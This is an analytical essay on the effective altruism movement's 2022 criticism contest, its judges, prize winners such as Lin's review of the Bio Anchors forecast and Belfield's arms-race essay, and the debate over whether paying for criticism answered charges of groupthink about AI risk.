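# Criticism contests and adversarial collaborations as answers to charges of groupthink about AI risk

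## The groupthink charge and what would answer it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It began around 2010 with questions about charity, such as which health programme saves the most lives per dollar. Many members later turned to existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and came to rank advanced AI as the largest such danger. The movement has supplied much of the money and staff for work on catastrophic risk from AI, but many people who worry about AI have no tie to it, and many effective altruists work on other causes, such as malaria or farm animals.

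Critics often accuse the people in the overlap of groupthink, meaning that they agree mainly because their group suppresses doubt and dissent, not because of the evidence. From 2022, some of their institutions responded by paying for criticism of themselves and funding structured arguments between worried experts and sceptical forecasters. People still dispute whether those exercises changed beliefs or mainly protected reputations.

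The charge got much of its force from the field's reliance on a few donors. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), a paper on how scholars study existential risk, lists the main funders. By its count, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million by 1 December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, not all of it about existential risk. It had also given over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Most of the other funders on the list were technology millionaires and billionaires, including Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Jaan Tallinn. A researcher who lost the goodwill of these donors would have had few others to ask for money. That doesn't show that anyone suppressed a doubt, but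 it does make voicing one riskier.

### What Janis meant by groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory in 1971 to explain how President Kennedy's very able advisers had approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In *Groupthink*, he defined the term as the way people think when the search for agreement in a close-knit group overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He found eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who voices doubt, keep their own doubts to themselves and take silence for agreement, so the group looks unanimous when it isn't. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader.

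A group can suffer from groupthink and still make room for dissenters. Janis described how President Johnson's inner circle "domesticated" people who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Doubters were welcome as long as they didn't voice their doubts to outsiders or challenge the group's fundamental assumptions. Johnson would greet one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Kennedy went further and invited Senator William Fulbright to put his misgivings to the Bay of Pigs planners, but when Fulbright finished, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

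Yet Janis also recommended inviting dissent. His nine remedies include outside experts who challenge the core members, a devil's advocate at meetings, and a "second-chance" meeting where everyone airs remaining doubts before the final decision. So paying for criticism could be a remedy of the kind Janis recommended or a new way to domesticate the critics, and only what the group does afterwards can show which.

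The evidence for the theory of groupthink is weak. In *Groupthink*, a review for *The Psychologist*, Aldag (2022) described an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven relationships ran significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag also pointed out that Janis reserved the label for cases with practically all the symptoms, together with their causes and consequences, and that he had in mind groups making decisions under severe stress. A movement of thousands of people who argue on internet forums is very different from Kennedy's cabinet. Aldag accepts the loose use of "groupthink" to mean too much agreement-seeking, provided people don't take examples of it as proof of the whole model. Most critics of the AI risk community use the word in that loose sense, which is the only fair sense in which to test the charge.

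Critics also tend to confuse groupthink with insularity, deference and cultishness. An insular group discounts outsiders, though its members may argue fiercely among themselves. Deference means adopting someone's view because you think they know more. This is often sensible, but it goes wrong when a hundred people copy one leader and then count themselves as a hundred independent opinions. Cultishness is a much more serious charge. It means that leaders bind members to themselves through ordeals, guilt or fear, and that nobody may treat those leaders as fallible. Groupthink can develop without such deliberate control. In Janis's model, as Aldag set it out, its causes include insulation, partisan leadership and similar backgrounds. A critic who shows that a community is homogeneous has therefore found a risk factor, but still has to show that doubts went unspoken or unheard.

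### "Democratising Risk" and its reception

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Tallinn had co-founded. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (the view that there is value in moving beyond the present human form), total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of well-being across all lives) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do now). They argued that few people hold all three views, yet the field had built its definitions of existential risk on them. Most of its researchers worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. Cremer and Kemp expected such a uniform group to make mistakes that a more varied one would catch. They cited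 work by Hong and Page in which diverse problem-solvers beat similar ones who were individually more accurate.

AI was one of their main examples. Scholars ranked it above dangers with far more data behind them, such as climate change, partly because nobody could yet rule out the speculative ways it might kill everyone. They wrote that a ranking so dependent on speculation will to some degree reflect the researchers' own preferences and biases. They also asked why a leading book in the field recommended research into safe AI over delaying or stopping AI development.

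All this makes a decent case that the field was homogeneous, though Hong and Page's result comes from theory and simulation and doesn't directly measure how often AI risk researchers get things wrong. The evidence for suppressed dissent comes from what happened to the paper. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the movement's online forum, called it the most emotionally draining paper the two had ever written. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the two chose because they expected them to disagree. Many of the effective altruists who read it engaged with it carefully. Others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These same people told the pair that the community was already diverse in its thinking and welcomed criticism. Some members thanked the pair in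 private and asked not to be named.

The funders replied in the comments. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, said he was sorry to hear it and offered to fund "red team" critiques. Another grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions, and a third commenter wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Cremer had never claimed that a funder punished anyone, and said she didn't know whether the fears were warranted. But even unwarranted fear can keep people quiet, and a promise in a comment thread is hard to judge until a critic applies for a grant.

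One reader suggested that the paper met hostility because it was poorly argued. The reader thought it took on too much, made claims without supporting them, and left out the standard case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. The reader also asked what "tried to prevent" publication had involved. The post gives no names or details that would settle the matter. A community can behave in much the same way whether it is rejecting a weak paper or protecting its assumptions, and its members will be inclined to see the first where critics see the second.

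Janis distinguished groupthink, where members have absorbed the group's norms and stop doubting without noticing, from deliberate silence under threat of punishment. Most of what Cremer reported is deliberate silence by people who knew they had doubts but kept quiet about them in public. This is still suppressed dissent, so it counts as groupthink in the loose sense of the word. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a prize can make it worthwhile to say what you already think, but it is much less obvious how a prize would produce a doubt that never formed.

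A year earlier, Cremer (2020) had come closer to Janis's own idea in *Objections to Value Alignment Between Effective Altruists*, which used "value-alignment" to mean agreement on fundamentals among the movement's members (nothing to do with aligning AI systems). Cremer argued that organisations hire and fund like-minded people because they work together efficiently. Members prize intelligence and look up to a few leaders for it, which makes deep criticism risky, because a person who questions a leader's choice may look too slow to understand it. Minor disagreement is welcome and, in nearly the same way as the domesticated dissenter, makes everyone more confident that the community can correct itself.

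Cremer's evidence was her own experience from 2015 to 2020, which she admitted might not generalise, and some surveys. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results, compared with 23% of philosophers. Cremer allowed that consequentialism might be correct, but suggested that otherwise the cause could be pre-selection, shared reading or "group think". Pre-selection seems the most likely of these, since a movement founded on doing the most good will attract people who already judge acts by results. One reader made roughly that point, and added that effective altruists tolerated opposition far better than almost any other subculture. Another conceded several of her complaints, including that members defer to leaders without checking whether the leaders know better.

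By 2022 the movement's leadership shared a milder form of the worry. In the opening talk of a conference that year, MacAskill warned that social movements can turn into clubs where certain beliefs mark who belongs, and that the danger grows if people must hold those beliefs to get funding. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) quoted the warning in *Announcing a contest*, which invited the public to criticise effective altruism for prize money. They named "over-deference" as one of the failures they hoped to prevent.

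### The tools

In a criticism contest, an organisation or movement pays for the best criticism of itself. The sponsor usually sets the criteria and picks the judges, which is the format's obvious weakness.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to find the faults in a plan, argument or organisation at its owner's request. The person doing it need not believe the case they make. (AI companies use the same phrase for attacks on their own models, a narrower practice.)

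An adversarial collaboration brings people who disagree into one project, under agreed rules, to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman started the practice in 2001, in a dispute over an error in judging probabilities. People who read a description of a woman often say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when researchers ask about frequencies (how many women out of a hundred) and that some people in the earlier studies had misread the word "and". Kahneman disagreed. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the procedure, in which both sides agree on the tests in advance, then carry them out with an arbiter's help. The published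 version of Kahneman's later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, opens with his remark that "People don't change their minds". Later research on these projects can help to test that claim.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accuracy on short-term questions about world events, such as whether a government will fall within the year. Superforecasters are attractive opponents for AI risk experts because they earned their reputation outside the field and have no career in it to protect. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about human extinction, so it is debatable how well superforecasters' skill carries over to those questions.

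### Telling belief change from reputational defence

If an exercise changes beliefs, there should be visible evidence of it. Participants might give different probabilities afterwards (forecasters call this an update), or somebody might correct an error in a published estimate or argument. A funder might move money, or an organisation might change its rules on who decides grants or how it handles conflicts of interest. Changes in funding or rules are stronger evidence, because people can restate a probability with little effort. None of these changes is conclusive, since funders move money for many reasons and probabilities shift with the news, so the timing and the reasons people give also matter. The absence of change is just as ambiguous, because people who hear a bad argument against their view ought to keep it.

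Reputational defence means using self-criticism to show outsiders that one is open-minded, whether or not anything changes. Its signs are that the criticised party controls the judging, prizes go to criticism that threatens nothing important, no change that requires sacrifice follows, and people later cite the exercise as proof of openness. The scholars who told Cremer and Kemp that the community welcomes criticism, while trying to stop theirs, had done something similar before there was any contest to cite. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023) addressed harmless criticism directly, complaining that few deep critiques, if any, won funding. Vaintrob and colleagues had said in advance that their contest was not about looking open-minded "in a performative way". They may well have meant it, but organisers of either kind of exercise would say this, so the judging and the aftermath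 are better evidence than the announcement.

One exercise can show both sets of signs, and the same person can want both results. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* calls for a joint project between a safety researcher and a sceptic, in the hope of clarifying where the two sides disagree and exposing each side's blind spots. Another hope is that a respected co-author would "legitimise x-risk concerns quite a bit".

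## The 2022 criticism contest: rules, judges and winners

Lizka Vaintrob, Fin Moorhouse and Joshua Monrad launched the contest in June 2022. Vaintrob looked after the content of the movement's forum for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Moorhouse was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Monrad worked on biosecurity at Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation. They had first shared their plan on 25 March in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022), posted under the forum names Lizka, finm and jtm. They hoped to offer about $100,000 for pieces that were critical, important, novel and constructive, and they asked readers what the plan was missing.

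Readers soon pointed out a problem with the "critical" criterion. If only negative pieces could win, someone who began with doubts about an idea but found it sound would have a reason to be more negative than the evidence warranted. Moorhouse agreed, and the final rules allowed an entry to conclude that the original work was right. Another reader feared that requiring novelty would discourage people from rechecking old work, and the organisers softened that criterion too.

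When the contest opened on 1 June, Vaintrob and colleagues said they wanted to reward work according to one question: "to what extent did this cause me to change my mind about something important?" A change in confidence also counted. They hoped entries would be critical, important, constructive, open about their evidence, aware of existing replies, novel and focused on a few claims, though no entry had to be all seven. The question is a good test for a contest meant to change beliefs, but it measured only whether the judges changed their minds.

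The organisers gave several reasons for paying for criticism. A company that serves its customers badly loses money, but a charity can keep raising funds while achieving little, so somebody has to check its work deliberately, which is often a thankless task. The organisers also wanted to hear from outside experts, give later critics good examples to follow, and counter "pluralistic ignorance", where people underestimate how many others share their doubts. This resembles one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, in which a group takes silence for agreement.

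Entrants could trace a claim back to its source, evaluate an organisation, red-team a plan they privately agreed with, work with an opponent on an adversarial collaboration, or put an outsider's criticism in its strongest form. The organisers discouraged personal attacks and guesses about people's motives. They welcomed arguments that the movement was too timid or not weird enough as much as arguments for caution. People could enter anonymously, which mattered because, by Cremer's account, some members of the community would thank a critic only in private.

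Winners would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000. The organisers also said they might award $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" in the movement. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Entries closed on 1 September. The results came out on 1 October, and nobody won the $100,000.

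### The judges

The panel announced in June had thirteen members, including the three organisers. Four had a formal tie to CEA: Vaintrob, Jessica McCurdy and Nicole Ross worked there, and Owen Cotton-Barratt sat on its board. Zachary Robinson was chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Moorhouse and one other judge were at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The rest included a law student, two doctoral students in AI and a pseudonymous blogger. Ross later stepped down, and the organisers brought in Aaron Gertler and Bruce Tsai to help with the volume of entries.

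One reader asked whether the organisers had considered judges from outside the movement. Moorhouse replied that a panel of insiders would show that the movement's big organisations were invested in the contest, and that people who knew the field well could best tell which criticisms it had underrated. Those reasons make sense for getting criticism acted on, but they are less reassuring if the aim is to find mistakes that insiders share, because judges tend to find attacks on their own assumptions weak.

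Judges had to recuse themselves from any entry they couldn't assess fairly, and entrants could ask for a particular judge's removal. Several judges recused themselves from critiques of organisations they knew from the inside. The rule couldn't be fully applied to *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (Mowshowitz, 2022), which criticised the contest for taking the movement's core assumptions as given. Every judge had a conflict of interest, so the organisers couldn't exclude them all. At least one stepped aside anyway, and the piece won an honourable mention.

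The panel received 341 entries, more than it had expected. It disqualified about 45, mostly because they predated the March cut-off, and picked about 60 finalists. The judges cast nearly 800 votes, a little over two per entry. Each entry got at least two votes, so two people could eliminate an entry, while each top prize winner and runner-up got at least four. Tsai and Gavin Leech, one of the doctoral students, together supplied more than a quarter of the scores. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, Leech (2022) reported reading 170 entries, half the total.

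No judge could veto a winner. The organisers thought vetoes would favour pieces that upset nobody, so they let entries win if a few judges strongly supported them, even when other judges doubted their value. They were thinking especially of attacks on the movement's basic framework. It was often unclear whether such a piece was helpful, but it would matter a great deal if it was. The rule protected unpopular arguments, but only those that had a strong supporter on the panel.

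### Where the money went

The judges paid $120,000 to 31 entries: $65,000 in top prizes, $35,000 to seven runners-up and $20,000 to twenty honourable mentions.

The largest sum, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two posts about GiveWell, a charity evaluator that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Bates, a self-described relative outsider, rebuilt GiveWell's model and found some minor errors, a confusing structure and one big omission. GiveWell had entered its best guess for each number without working out how much the final answer would change if those guesses were wrong. Health economists have standard tools for this, which Bates explained in the second post. Applying them to GiveWell's model suggested that settling moral disagreements would matter more than settling factual ones.

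The judges liked the posts' rigour and the many concrete improvements Bates proposed. An outside expert called the rebuilt model a gift to GiveWell, because such work is tedious and rarely earns thanks. But the judges couldn't tell whether the findings should change which charities GiveWell recommends, and some thought Bates exaggerated in calling the omission "extremely severe". They also doubted that the lessons would carry over well to areas that rely less on measurement, which would include most work on AI risk.

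Lukas Gloor won $20,000 for an essay on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. Philosophers usually approach it by ranking whole outcomes from better to worse, but Gloor started from individuals deciding how to live. In his view, everyone must follow a minimal morality that amounts to "don't be a jerk", but may otherwise choose which larger goals to pursue. The judges thought this made room for strong intuitions that the usual approach leaves out. They also thought it gave a better version of "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an act can be good or bad only because of its effects on particular people. They found the essay very abstract, and wanted it to discuss whether its framing would help people relate to the movement's ideas in a healthier way.

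Gloor's essay bears indirectly on existential risk. Tan Zhi Xuan, the panel's other doctoral student in AI and a self-described leftist who rejects consequentialism, took it to mean that nobody is obliged to care about creating happy people in the future. Anyone who accepts that view has to give up one of the main longtermist arguments for preventing extinction, but can still make the simpler argument that extinction would kill everyone alive.

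Some runners-up criticised powerful organisations. Nuño Sempere estimated that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health. One anonymous author listed years of problems at CEA, including understaffing and a shortage of project evaluations, and another faulted Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. The organisers therefore paid for criticism of CEA and of the movement's largest funder, which counts against the idea that only harmless criticism could win. Still, the judges noted that many of the problems at CEA dated from an earlier, turbulent period, and Sempere's criticism was about criminal justice, not AI. The remaining runners-up were Belfield's essay on arms races, a technical piece by Toby Crisford on reasoning about past catastrophes, and broader critiques of the movement by Tyler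 Alterman and Michael Nielsen.

Only two of the 31 winning entries, Jennifer Lin's review of a forecast and Haydn Belfield's essay, were directly about AI risk. Together they earned $25,000, about a fifth of the prize money. Crisford's piece and three honourable mentions, by David Thorstad, Richard Pettigrew and Eli Lifland, dealt with existential risk or the value of the far future in general. The contest covered the whole movement, so the small share for AI is not in itself a sign of avoidance.

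### Lin on the "biological anchors" forecast

Lin won $20,000 for reviewing a report that many people relied on. In that 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used comparisons with biology to forecast when someone would build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) cites a 2023 survey about whose views people deferred to on this question. Cotra's report came second, behind "inside view", meaning a person's own reasoning. If the community did defer too much, Cotra's report was a good place to look for mistakes.

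Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and when somebody would be able to afford it. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Cotra made several estimates of what a transformative system would need, some of which started from the human brain. The highest, the "evolution anchor", started from all the computation that animals' nervous systems have carried out since the first neurons, and came to about 10^41 operations, a billion billion times what GPT-3 needed. She took a weighted average of the estimates, then projected how fast spending would rise, computation would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

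The evolution anchor was supposed to set an upper limit on the computation needed to produce human-level intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so researchers with that much computation could, at worst, copy the process. Lin replied that a search also needs a set of designs to search through. If researchers define the set too narrowly, it may contain nothing that works, and if they define it too broadly, they may never find the design that does. Nobody knew how to define a set that avoided both problems. Lin also pointed out that evolution took place in an environment, and that simulating one would take additional computation.

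Lin's other main doubt was whether the AI designs of 2022 could reach human-level ability just by getting bigger. Cotra's report had mentioned a theorem that simple neural networks, if large enough, can approximate practically any function. Lin objected that a network may be able to represent a solution without learning it from examples. A simple network could in principle do addition, but if it trains only on small sums, it won't learn to add larger numbers. When a reader protested that the argument covered only the simplest kind of network, Lin agreed and said the review had never claimed to prove that other kinds would fail. This was a large concession, because the leading language models of 2022 had more complicated designs.

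After the contest, Lin shared the review on another forum (Lin 2022, *A review of the Bio Anchors report*), where a reader summarized the dispute as whether the brain depends on some "special sauce", a design outside current algorithms that researchers wouldn't find by imitating evolution. The reader put Lin's probability at about 50% and Cotra's at 10%, and thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted this summary and said that, as long as nobody could estimate the amount of special sauce, Cotra's calculations might not persuade people who thought it was large. The question was therefore a crux, meaning that its answer would be expected to change someone's view of the larger dispute, but neither Lin nor the reader had much beyond intuition for answering it.

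The judges praised Lin for challenging central assumptions in a standard reference and for being frank about what the review left unsettled. They complained that the review showed why readers needn't accept Cotra's conclusions but didn't help them form their own, even though people who had to make decisions in the meantime still needed some estimate.

Ahuja and Schmidt list both of Lin's objections to the evolution anchor as reasons to raise it, which would push the forecast for transformative AI later. By 2026 it was clear that Cotra had erred in the opposite direction. Alexander traces most of the error to the speed at which algorithms improved. Cotra had expected their efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation, which counts both the hardware and how well researchers use it, grew 10.7-fold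 a year instead of 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes nearly eleven years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one. Progress also continued without the kind of new paradigm that Lin's doubts about existing designs might have led people to expect. Lin was right that one poorly understood number could dominate the forecast, but it was the rate of algorithmic progress rather than the number Lin had questioned. Cotra had written in the report that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

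### Belfield on imagined arms races

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, warned that people who fear AI might one day help to rush its development. The essay, which won $5,000, bases this warning on two American crash programmes that began with mistaken fears about an enemy.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. Then, afraid that Hitler would get an atomic bomb, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start a programme. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. But Germany had decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its leaders expected a bomb to arrive too late for the war and needed the workers and materials elsewhere, and their chief physicist couldn't rule out that an explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Belfield thought the American project might have brought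 nuclear weapons forward by a decade.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Daniel Ellsberg and other analysts worked on nuclear strategy. The US Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. A secret 1961 estimate put the number at four, against about forty American missiles. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had driven a rapid American build-up.

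Belfield feared that researchers would come to believe in an "AGI gap" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). They might decide that a reckless rival, most likely China, had a better than 10% chance of building AGI first, and call for an American sprint. At the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, that would cost about $84 billion a year. If the rival wasn't racing, the sprint would mainly bring dangerous AI closer before anyone had made it safe. Belfield advised getting good evidence that a race exists, being suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and remembering that governments can't sprint without scientists, who can refuse.

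The passages about daily life at RAND bear most closely on groupthink. Ellsberg recalled colleagues who talked about nothing but work at lunch and felt they were literally saving the world. He and another young analyst didn't join the generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect. Belfield had heard people in the AI risk community say the same about pensions. Yet RAND's analysts disagreed openly. When Ellsberg offered an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him he was "absolutely wrong", and Ellsberg was delighted to have found people who argued like that. They argued about everything except the missile gap, a false premise they had accepted from classified intelligence.

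Bad information explains RAND's mistake better than fear of speaking up does, but officials did suppress some dissent. They sidelined the Army's and Navy's doubts about the missile gap. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project on learning that there was no German bomb programme to deter. He had to hide his reasons from his colleagues or risk deportation.

One reader accused Belfield of hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and being second would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but found it striking that accurate information didn't stop either build-up once it arrived. Another reader pointed out that the essay passed quickly over cases where a country had underestimated its rival. For instance, the United States had expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build its own bomb, and it took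 four. Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake was more common. That is a fair defence of a more modest essay, but it doesn't settle how suspicious people should be of the next reported race.

The judges valued the essay's concrete account of how well-meaning people could cause a catastrophe, and thought many readers should take it more to heart. They found the recommendations vague and weren't sure how much of the lesson the community already knew. Leech, a judge who put the essay among his favourites for improving the movement, took seriously a charge very close to groupthink. He was worried by an apparent "information cascade" in AI risk circles, in which people adopt a view because others have, until its popularity is a poor guide to the evidence.

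### The entry on AI takeover

Neither prize-winning entry on AI disputed the central worry. Lin questioned a date, and Belfield took the danger for granted. James Fodor came closer to disputing it by criticising three forum articles, by Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, that described how a highly capable AI might seize control of the Earth's resources. Xuan praised Fodor's critique and agreed that such stories often seemed "way too quick and subjective in their reasoning". The critique won no prize, but its conclusion may have had little to do with that, since Fodor called it brief and said a lack of time had limited it to the three articles. The panel published joint assessments only of the winners, so outsiders can't tell whether the other judges found the argument weak, underdeveloped or unwelcome.

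## What the contest missed and what it changed

Zvi Mowshowitz published his objection to the contest while it was still open for entries. He was glad it existed and offered real money, and he thought the choice of winners would be an informative experiment. But he suspected the organisers wanted criticism of effective altruism's tactics, and perhaps its strategy, only from people who accepted its basic assumptions.

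### The 21 assumptions

Mowshowitz listed 21 of these assumptions. Some are moral: that utilitarianism is right and its rivals are mistakes, that suffering is what makes things bad, and that you shouldn't value yourself or your family above strangers. Others concern method, such as preferring what people can measure and giving out money through grant applications. The rest are social expectations that members will recruit others, protect the movement's reputation and, in many circles, be vegan if they want to be taken seriously.

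He supported some items on the list, including doing what works, caring about how many people an action affects, and treating existential risk as extremely important. But he rejected 13 of the 21 and thought effective altruists took another four too far. He admitted that so much disagreement probably meant a shorter list would describe the problem better.

Mowshowitz's evidence was a close reading of the announcement. The organisers preferred "constructive" entries that recommended a specific, realistic action. He compared this to the workplace rule that you don't tell the boss about a problem unless you have a solution, which silences anyone who thinks the whole plan should stop. He thought most of the suggested formats, such as checking citations or evaluating an organisation, would reveal only local mistakes. He also distrusted the suggestion that insiders restate an outsider's criticism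 in its strongest form, because an insider will be tempted to replace the argument with a more familiar one.

Mowshowitz conceded that, read literally, the rules didn't exclude anything. Vaintrob and colleagues had explicitly invited philosophical critiques alongside fact-checks. His claim was about the impression the rules would give potential critics, which is hard to test. One reader did comment under the results, apparently years later, that they had wanted to write a fundamental critique in 2022 but hadn't been sure it would be welcome. But that reader cited Mowshowitz, so his essay may have helped create the impression. The reader had also found the task overwhelming.

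### "EA judo"

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen used the term "EA judo" for a reply that treats a criticism of effective altruism as a contribution to it. Suppose a critic argues that economic growth helps poor people more than malaria nets do. An effective altruist can reply that this is a disagreement about how to do the most good, so the critic has joined the project, and the movement will improve if the critic is right. Nielsen thought at least half of the outside criticism he had heard was open to this reply.

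Nielsen partly admired the move. Most ideologies are fairly static, whereas effective altruists keep trying to improve their answer to what is good, much as scientists do with how the world works. But he also thought that judo could hide failure. Communists and libertarians can say of each failed experiment that it wasn't the real thing. Sometimes they have a point, but if they need the excuse often enough, something is wrong with their principles. Nielsen likewise counted a movement's repeated failure to carry out its principle as a fault in the principle.

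He cited a Twitter exchange about members who fall into a "misery trap", feeling guilty about anything they keep for themselves. A defender replied that good effective altruists allow for this, and blamed the people who got trapped rather than effective altruism.

Judo is a different problem from the suppression of dissent that Cremer described. The critic gets a hearing and even thanks, but nobody has to reconsider the foundations. This is close to what Janis meant by domesticating a dissenter. Judo is not always an evasion, though, because it is the correct reply to a critic who is arguing only about malaria nets.

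### Alexander's reply

In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued, against complaints like Mowshowitz's, that institutions find it easy to accept sweeping criticism but hard to accept specific criticism. He had written most of the essay before Mowshowitz's appeared, because he expected somebody to make the opposite case. The story that powerful people welcome only harmless criticism is so familiar, he wrote, that readers would believe it whether or not it was true.

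His main comparison was with his own profession. The American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting had many sessions on racism and bias in psychiatry, and psychiatrists readily agree that their field has these faults. But some get offended when asked why they prescribe esketamine for depression instead of ordinary ketamine. That question implies that they are failing their patients and should learn about an unfamiliar drug, whereas the charge of systemic racism doesn't imply that any particular psychiatrist did anything wrong.

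Alexander found the same contrast in criticism of effective altruism. One forum post accused the movement of being too individualist and of ignoring how interconnected everything is. He could have predicted its conclusion, couldn't name anyone who would lose status from it, and didn't know what to do about it. Nuño Sempere's essay on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants differed in all these respects, and Alexander sensed that it had upset people despite their polite replies. He thought big changes of outlook usually start from small anomalies, such as the slight error astronomers found in Newtonian predictions of Mercury's orbit, and that a hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a deeper fault.

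This is a good argument that an attack on foundations can be perfectly safe, but it doesn't show that such attacks usually are. Alexander judged criticisms by how much they upset people, but people can get upset about a minor criticism and ignore a serious one. He also chose an easy example, since a grantmaker could accept that "we are all interconnected" without changing any grants. A grantmaker who came to agree with Mowshowitz that utilitarianism is mistaken might have to rethink many of them.

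Mowshowitz's essay also meets much of Alexander's test, since it criticised particular sentences written by identifiable people. In a reply included in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Mowshowitz explained that he had gone into such detail partly because people responded to his first complaints on Twitter by asking exactly what was wrong.

### How the judges responded

Nielsen won $5,000 and Mowshowitz $1,000. The judges called Nielsen's essay a very strong critique of effective altruism as a whole, and several had used its phrase "EA judo" more than once since reading it, but they wished he had proposed an alternative. They enjoyed Mowshowitz's list of assumptions but found the essay long and convoluted, and many disagreed with its claims about criticism. They also marked it down partly for lacking concrete recommendations, a criterion the essay had attacked.

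The panel was divided. Xuan basically agreed with Mowshowitz. Leech disagreed with the essay but was impressed by the list, in which he found only two errors. Xuan also quoted Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel made up of people strongly opposed to effective altruism. Nielsen suspected they would pick different winners. A second panel would have been an easy way to find out how much the choice of judges mattered.

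The two prizes show that the judges were willing to pay people who attacked the framework, which counts against the strongest version of Mowshowitz's complaint. But they don't show that any judge came to doubt the framework. If Nielsen is right about judo, a well-liked critic should expect a prize even if no judge did.

Leech offered a more hopeful explanation. He thought fundamental criticism rarely changes people's minds as they read it. It makes them notice a problem for slightly longer the next time it comes up, and after about three years they think differently and no longer remember why. He may well be right, but then for those three years nobody could tell a successful critique from one that had no effect.

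### Was the winning criticism mild?

A forum commenter, relying on the organisers' summaries, later concluded that only four of the 31 winning entries criticised effective altruism itself. The commenter counted an entry if a sceptical outsider might have made the same criticism, or if it might lead a member to think less of the movement or even leave. The four were Nielsen's essay, Tyler Alterman's account of an all-consuming commitment to doing good, Abraham Rowe's list of critiques he wanted to read, and an essay on disillusionment by an author called Helen. The commenter left out Mowshowitz, who had criticised the contest rather than the movement.

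All four are on the list, but the rule depends on guessing what would shake a member's confidence. For example, Elizabeth van Nostrand's winning entry accused effective altruists of neglecting the nutritional risks of vegan diets. The judges thought this might be a bad sign about how the community reasons, and it could easily have been a fifth item on the list.

Counting by the organisers' own headings is less subjective. The organisers put two runners-up under broad criticism of effective altruism and seven honourable mentions under its "real-world dynamics", for a total of nine. This leaves out four philosophical critiques of the movement's foundations, which would bring the total to thirteen. Lukas Gloor rejected the usual way of ranking outcomes. Richard Pettigrew challenged the standard theory of decisions under risk, on which much longtermist reasoning depends. Spencer Greenberg argued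 that effective altruism fits badly with the view that there are no objective moral truths. Nicolas Côté and Bastian Steuwer showed that estimating the good done by each extra dollar can mislead when benefits come in large lumps.

| Rule for counting an entry | Entries (of 31) | Prize money (of $120,000) |
|---|---|---|
| It might make a member think less of the movement or leave | 4 | $12,000 |
| The organisers listed it as broad criticism or as criticism of the movement's real-world dynamics | 9 | $17,000 |
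| As in the row above, or it attacked the movement's philosophical foundations | 13 | $40,000 |

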